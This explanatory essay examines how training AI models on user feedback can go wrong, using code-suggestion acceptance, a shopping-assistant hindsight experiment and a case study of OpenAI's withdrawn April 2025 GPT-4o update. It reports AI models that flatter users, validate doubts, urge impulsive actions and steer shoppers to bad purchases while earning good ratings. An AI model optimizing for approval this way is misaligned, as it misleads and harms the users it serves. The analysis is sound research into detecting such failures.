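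Programmers usually accept a code suggestion before running it. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted suggestions from the smaller CodeLlama model more often than those from the larger one, even though the larger one saved them more time. Training on acceptance alone could therefore favor code that looks right at a glance.

Whether the developer measures the number of acceptances or the acceptance rate also matters. Suppose an assistant has 100 chances to suggest code. Programmers would accept 60% of its suggestions in 20 easy places, such as the end of a familiar line, and 10% in the 80 harder places. If it always makes a suggestion, they accept 20 out of 100. If it makes suggestions only in the easy places, they accept 12 out of 20. The acceptance rate triples, but the programmers miss eight suggestions they would have accepted.

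They have also escaped 72 unwanted interruptions, so the quieter assistant may still be better. The developer can make this choice openly by giving the assistant one point for each accepted suggestion and taking away *c* points for each rejected one. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion is worth making when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

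If a rejection subtracts a third of a point, the assistant should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so it would make none in the harder places. If a rejection subtracts a twentieth of a point, the threshold is about 5% and the assistant should make all 100 suggestions. The developer can't determine the right penalty from acceptance data, because it depends on how much the interruptions slow people down.

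A better reward would also depend on what later happens to the code. If a programmer accepts a suggestion but deletes it a minute later, the deletion corrects the first signal. A failed test may also correct it, even if the programmer hasn't noticed the error. Both checks can still miss a security flaw for months.

### What separated the successes from the failures

These experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of feedback, so it is hard to tell why some worked by comparing their main results. The most useful evidence comes from cases where researchers changed mainly one thing.

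*RLHS* trained one shopping assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave before learning how their purchase had turned out, and another on ratings they gave afterward. About 100 real people then used each assistant.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
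| Value of the customer's choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A choice scored 1 if the customer bought the cheapest suitable product, 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature they needed. Customers of the first assistant averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing. Yet their immediate ratings were as good as the other group's.

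Among people who used the assistant trained on later ratings, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better choices. Among people who used the other assistant, there was no detectable link between the two. The question, the task and the kind of customer were the same for both assistants, so whether the ratings were informative depended on how the developer had trained the assistant. Evidence that users' ratings of an assistant are valid may therefore stop applying once the developer trains it on those ratings.

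Chandna and colleagues mainly changed the inputs to the model and the reward model, giving both the full passage. With that change, a reward based on ordinary people's votes was accompanied by a large gain in accuracy. This counts against the idea that feedback from non-experts inevitably teaches a model to mislead. Users can reward a correct answer if they, or a reward model used in their place, can recognize it. Shoppers can judge an answer once the product arrives, and programmers often can once they run the code, but someone who gives a heart to a comforting message about a medical symptom usually can't.

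The developer also needs a measure of success that is separate from the feedback. Luo and colleagues could count correctly solved problems, so they would have noticed if comments pleased without helping. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the helpfulness scores revealed a drawback that the hearts did not. A separate measure doesn't make the feedback more valid, but the developer can use it to decide when to stop training on the feedback or give it less weight.

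A developer can also limit what the feedback rewards. If the developer just adds weighted scores, enough warmth can make up for a mistake. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for warmth, while a friendly answer with an error scores 1.2 and 2. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for warmth, the friendly answer wins by 1.44 to 1.05. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score of 1.4 would exclude the friendly answer, and hearts would affect the choice only among answers that meet the minimum. This works only if the helpfulness score reflects the error, which it may not do if the annotators whose judgments it is based on missed the same mistakes as the users.

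## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and released it because trial users liked it. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it was too flattering. The public record consists mainly of two accounts by OpenAI and an investigation by The New York Times.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Users complained right away that the chatbot was telling them they were geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was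 a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

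OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer one on May 2. In the first, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. The second describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it released it.

### What changed in training

Each major update to GPT-4o combined many small changes that OpenAI had first tested separately. The April update included changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. For user feedback, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in reinforcement learning, which already covered qualities such as correctness and safety.

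OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial individually but had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a reward can weaken the primary signal even if the existing rewards keep their relative weights. For example, if the primary signal carries 60% of the total weight and a new reward takes 20%, the primary signal's share falls to 48%. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It did not publish the actual weights or explain what the primary signal measured.

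OpenAI's two accounts differ on how new its use of thumbs ratings was. On April 29, it described the ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models to behave, but on May 2 it described the reward based on them as an addition in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had already used the ratings in some other way, for example to choose training examples.

### What each check could detect

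OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it, including offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of requests. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and could detect a decline only in what OpenAI had thought to test. Its pre-launch tests did not cover sycophancy, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. Some staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the omission was avoidable.

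The safety evaluations that could block a launch tested mostly for harm by malicious users. Such tests could easily miss the harm a sycophantic model can do to a sincere user who asks whether to stop taking a medicine or quit a job.

OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, which it compared in A/B tests. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. These results probably reflected a real preference. But thumbs ratings had also helped train the model, so good thumbs ratings in the test partly confirmed that training had achieved its aim and could not show whether that aim was a good one.

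The return rate wasn't an independent check either, because flattery could raise both ratings and return visits. OpenAI also had reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. In its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which began in 2024 and included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people use it more, but even then, heavy use would be a poor sign that users are doing well.

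Averages could also have hidden serious harm to a small group, such as users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whom OpenAI later estimated at 0.07% of users.

The expert testers were few and had no formal measure, but they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and spent a lot of time talking to each new version, so they could notice that this one praised everything. OpenAI calls this testing "vibe checks", which Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, took as more evidence that the whole industry relies on vibes. In this case, the vibe check was the only test that gave a warning before the release.

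User self-report did eventually expose the problem, through public complaints. People who post about a chatbot aren't a representative sample, so the complaints don't show that most users disliked the update. But these users explained what was wrong, and anyone who read several complaints could see that the model's praise was indiscriminate.

### The decision to launch

Some testers felt the update was slightly off, but the evaluations and A/B tests looked good. OpenAI chose to launch it because trial users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

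The accounts disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the team's discussion never reached the formal test results, or OpenAI's summary understated it.

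The testers' warning is easy to overrate in hindsight. They may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI has not published a record of how often they were right. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, too few to estimate the testers' accuracy reliably.

OpenAI could also have tested the testers' impression with a measurement, instead of trusting either them or the users. For example, it could have given 50 flawed business plans to both versions of the model and had people who didn't know which version wrote each answer count the answers with undeserved praise. If the share had risen from 30% to 60%, the difference would have been about three times the standard error, so 50 well-chosen requests could have been enough to reveal the bias.

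### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce smaller updates along with their known limitations. In the April 29 account, it said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and let them choose between several personalities.

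In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Users can now choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a post in a lawyer's newsletter, reports that OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o in February 2026.

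The promise to let testers' concerns block a launch is harder to check from outside, because a blocked launch leaves little public evidence. Commercial pressure to please users has continued. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Experts and some users had again disagreed about which model was better, although the users who missed the old model may have lost something they valued.

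OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. It defended the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Some critics argued that companies should use such ratings only to assess models, not to train them. That rule would have prevented the new reward but not the mistaken launch decision, in which OpenAI used ratings to assess the model.

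OpenAI's defense is also stronger for thumbs-down than for thumbs-up. Staff can use a thumbs-down to find a broken answer, and they can check whether the user was right before training on the rating. This wouldn't help with a flattering answer that pleased the user, because nobody would have reported it.

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help when users discover their mistakes, as the shoppers in the hindsight experiments did. It would help less when a user still believes months later that ChatGPT has revealed a secret to them.

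### What the states allege

In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, about sycophantic chatbots. They defined sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, so their concern covers both individual bad answers and how companies train models.

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to affirm whatever users tell it, because longer conversations bring in training data and paid subscriptions. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and details about sycophancy, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)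 reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona's attorney general comes closest to a claim about training, alleging in a press release that OpenAI embedded "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms its safeguards (quoted in RadarOnline, *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children*, 2026).

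Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that no court had established these allegations when the eight states sued. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

The states allege a deliberate design, while OpenAI describes a side effect that it failed to notice. The Times reporting suggests that OpenAI favored HH partly because people returned to it more often, but not that anyone wanted the model to flatter them. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update also suggests that it did not intend this much flattery. But according to the lawyer's newsletter, the states may not need to prove intent to flatter. They could argue that OpenAI treated consumers unfairly because it knew that approval and accuracy conflicted, but still designed the product for approval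 and released it without adequate tests. What the testers told OpenAI before the launch could then be important evidence.

The suits do not always separate the April update from earlier versions of GPT-4o. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission about the update while discussing several people harmed after using GPT-4o, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to the complaint, Raine died the day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at TED2025. The recording it cites is dated April 15, nine days before the release began, so the withdrawn update can't have contributed to his death, although an earlier version might have.

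### What one case can establish

The update almost certainly made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Complaints began as soon as OpenAI released it, and the company confirmed the change. It is much less certain how much of the increase came from the thumbs reward. Employees told the Times that teams had examined the parts of HH and identified one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In its May 2 account, OpenAI instead attributes the problem to several changes combined.

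Because the update combined several changes, the failure may have had no single cause. Suppose that training originally favored a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.4 points. The thumbs reward narrows this gap by 0.25, and changes to memory and data narrow it by 0.1 each. Each change passes when tested alone, because the candid answer stays ahead. Together they shift the scores by 0.45, which is enough for the flattering answer to win. Undoing any one of the three would have prevented the failure, so OpenAI could truthfully say that the thumbs reward was necessary without showing that it would have caused the failure alone.

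Sycophancy had also started before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Soon after the April release, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, which OpenAI then restored. The company kept it partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. Thumbs ratings could have contributed to the sycophancy of both versions if OpenAI was already using them in training before April, as the April 29 account implies, but if it first used them in April, something else must have caused the earlier sycophancy.

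Other evidence makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. In randomized experiments, people gave higher ratings to a model that took their side, and Meta's chatbot became more cheerful and less helpful as Meta gave more weight to users' heart reactions. Neither result shows how large the effect was in GPT-4o.

To measure the thumbs reward's effect on sycophancy, OpenAI could retrain the April model without that reward, keep every other change, and count how often each version praises bad ideas. It could then add only the thumbs reward to the March version and make the same comparison. If sycophancy fell sharply in the first comparison but barely rose in the second, the reward had increased sycophancy mainly in combination with the other changes.
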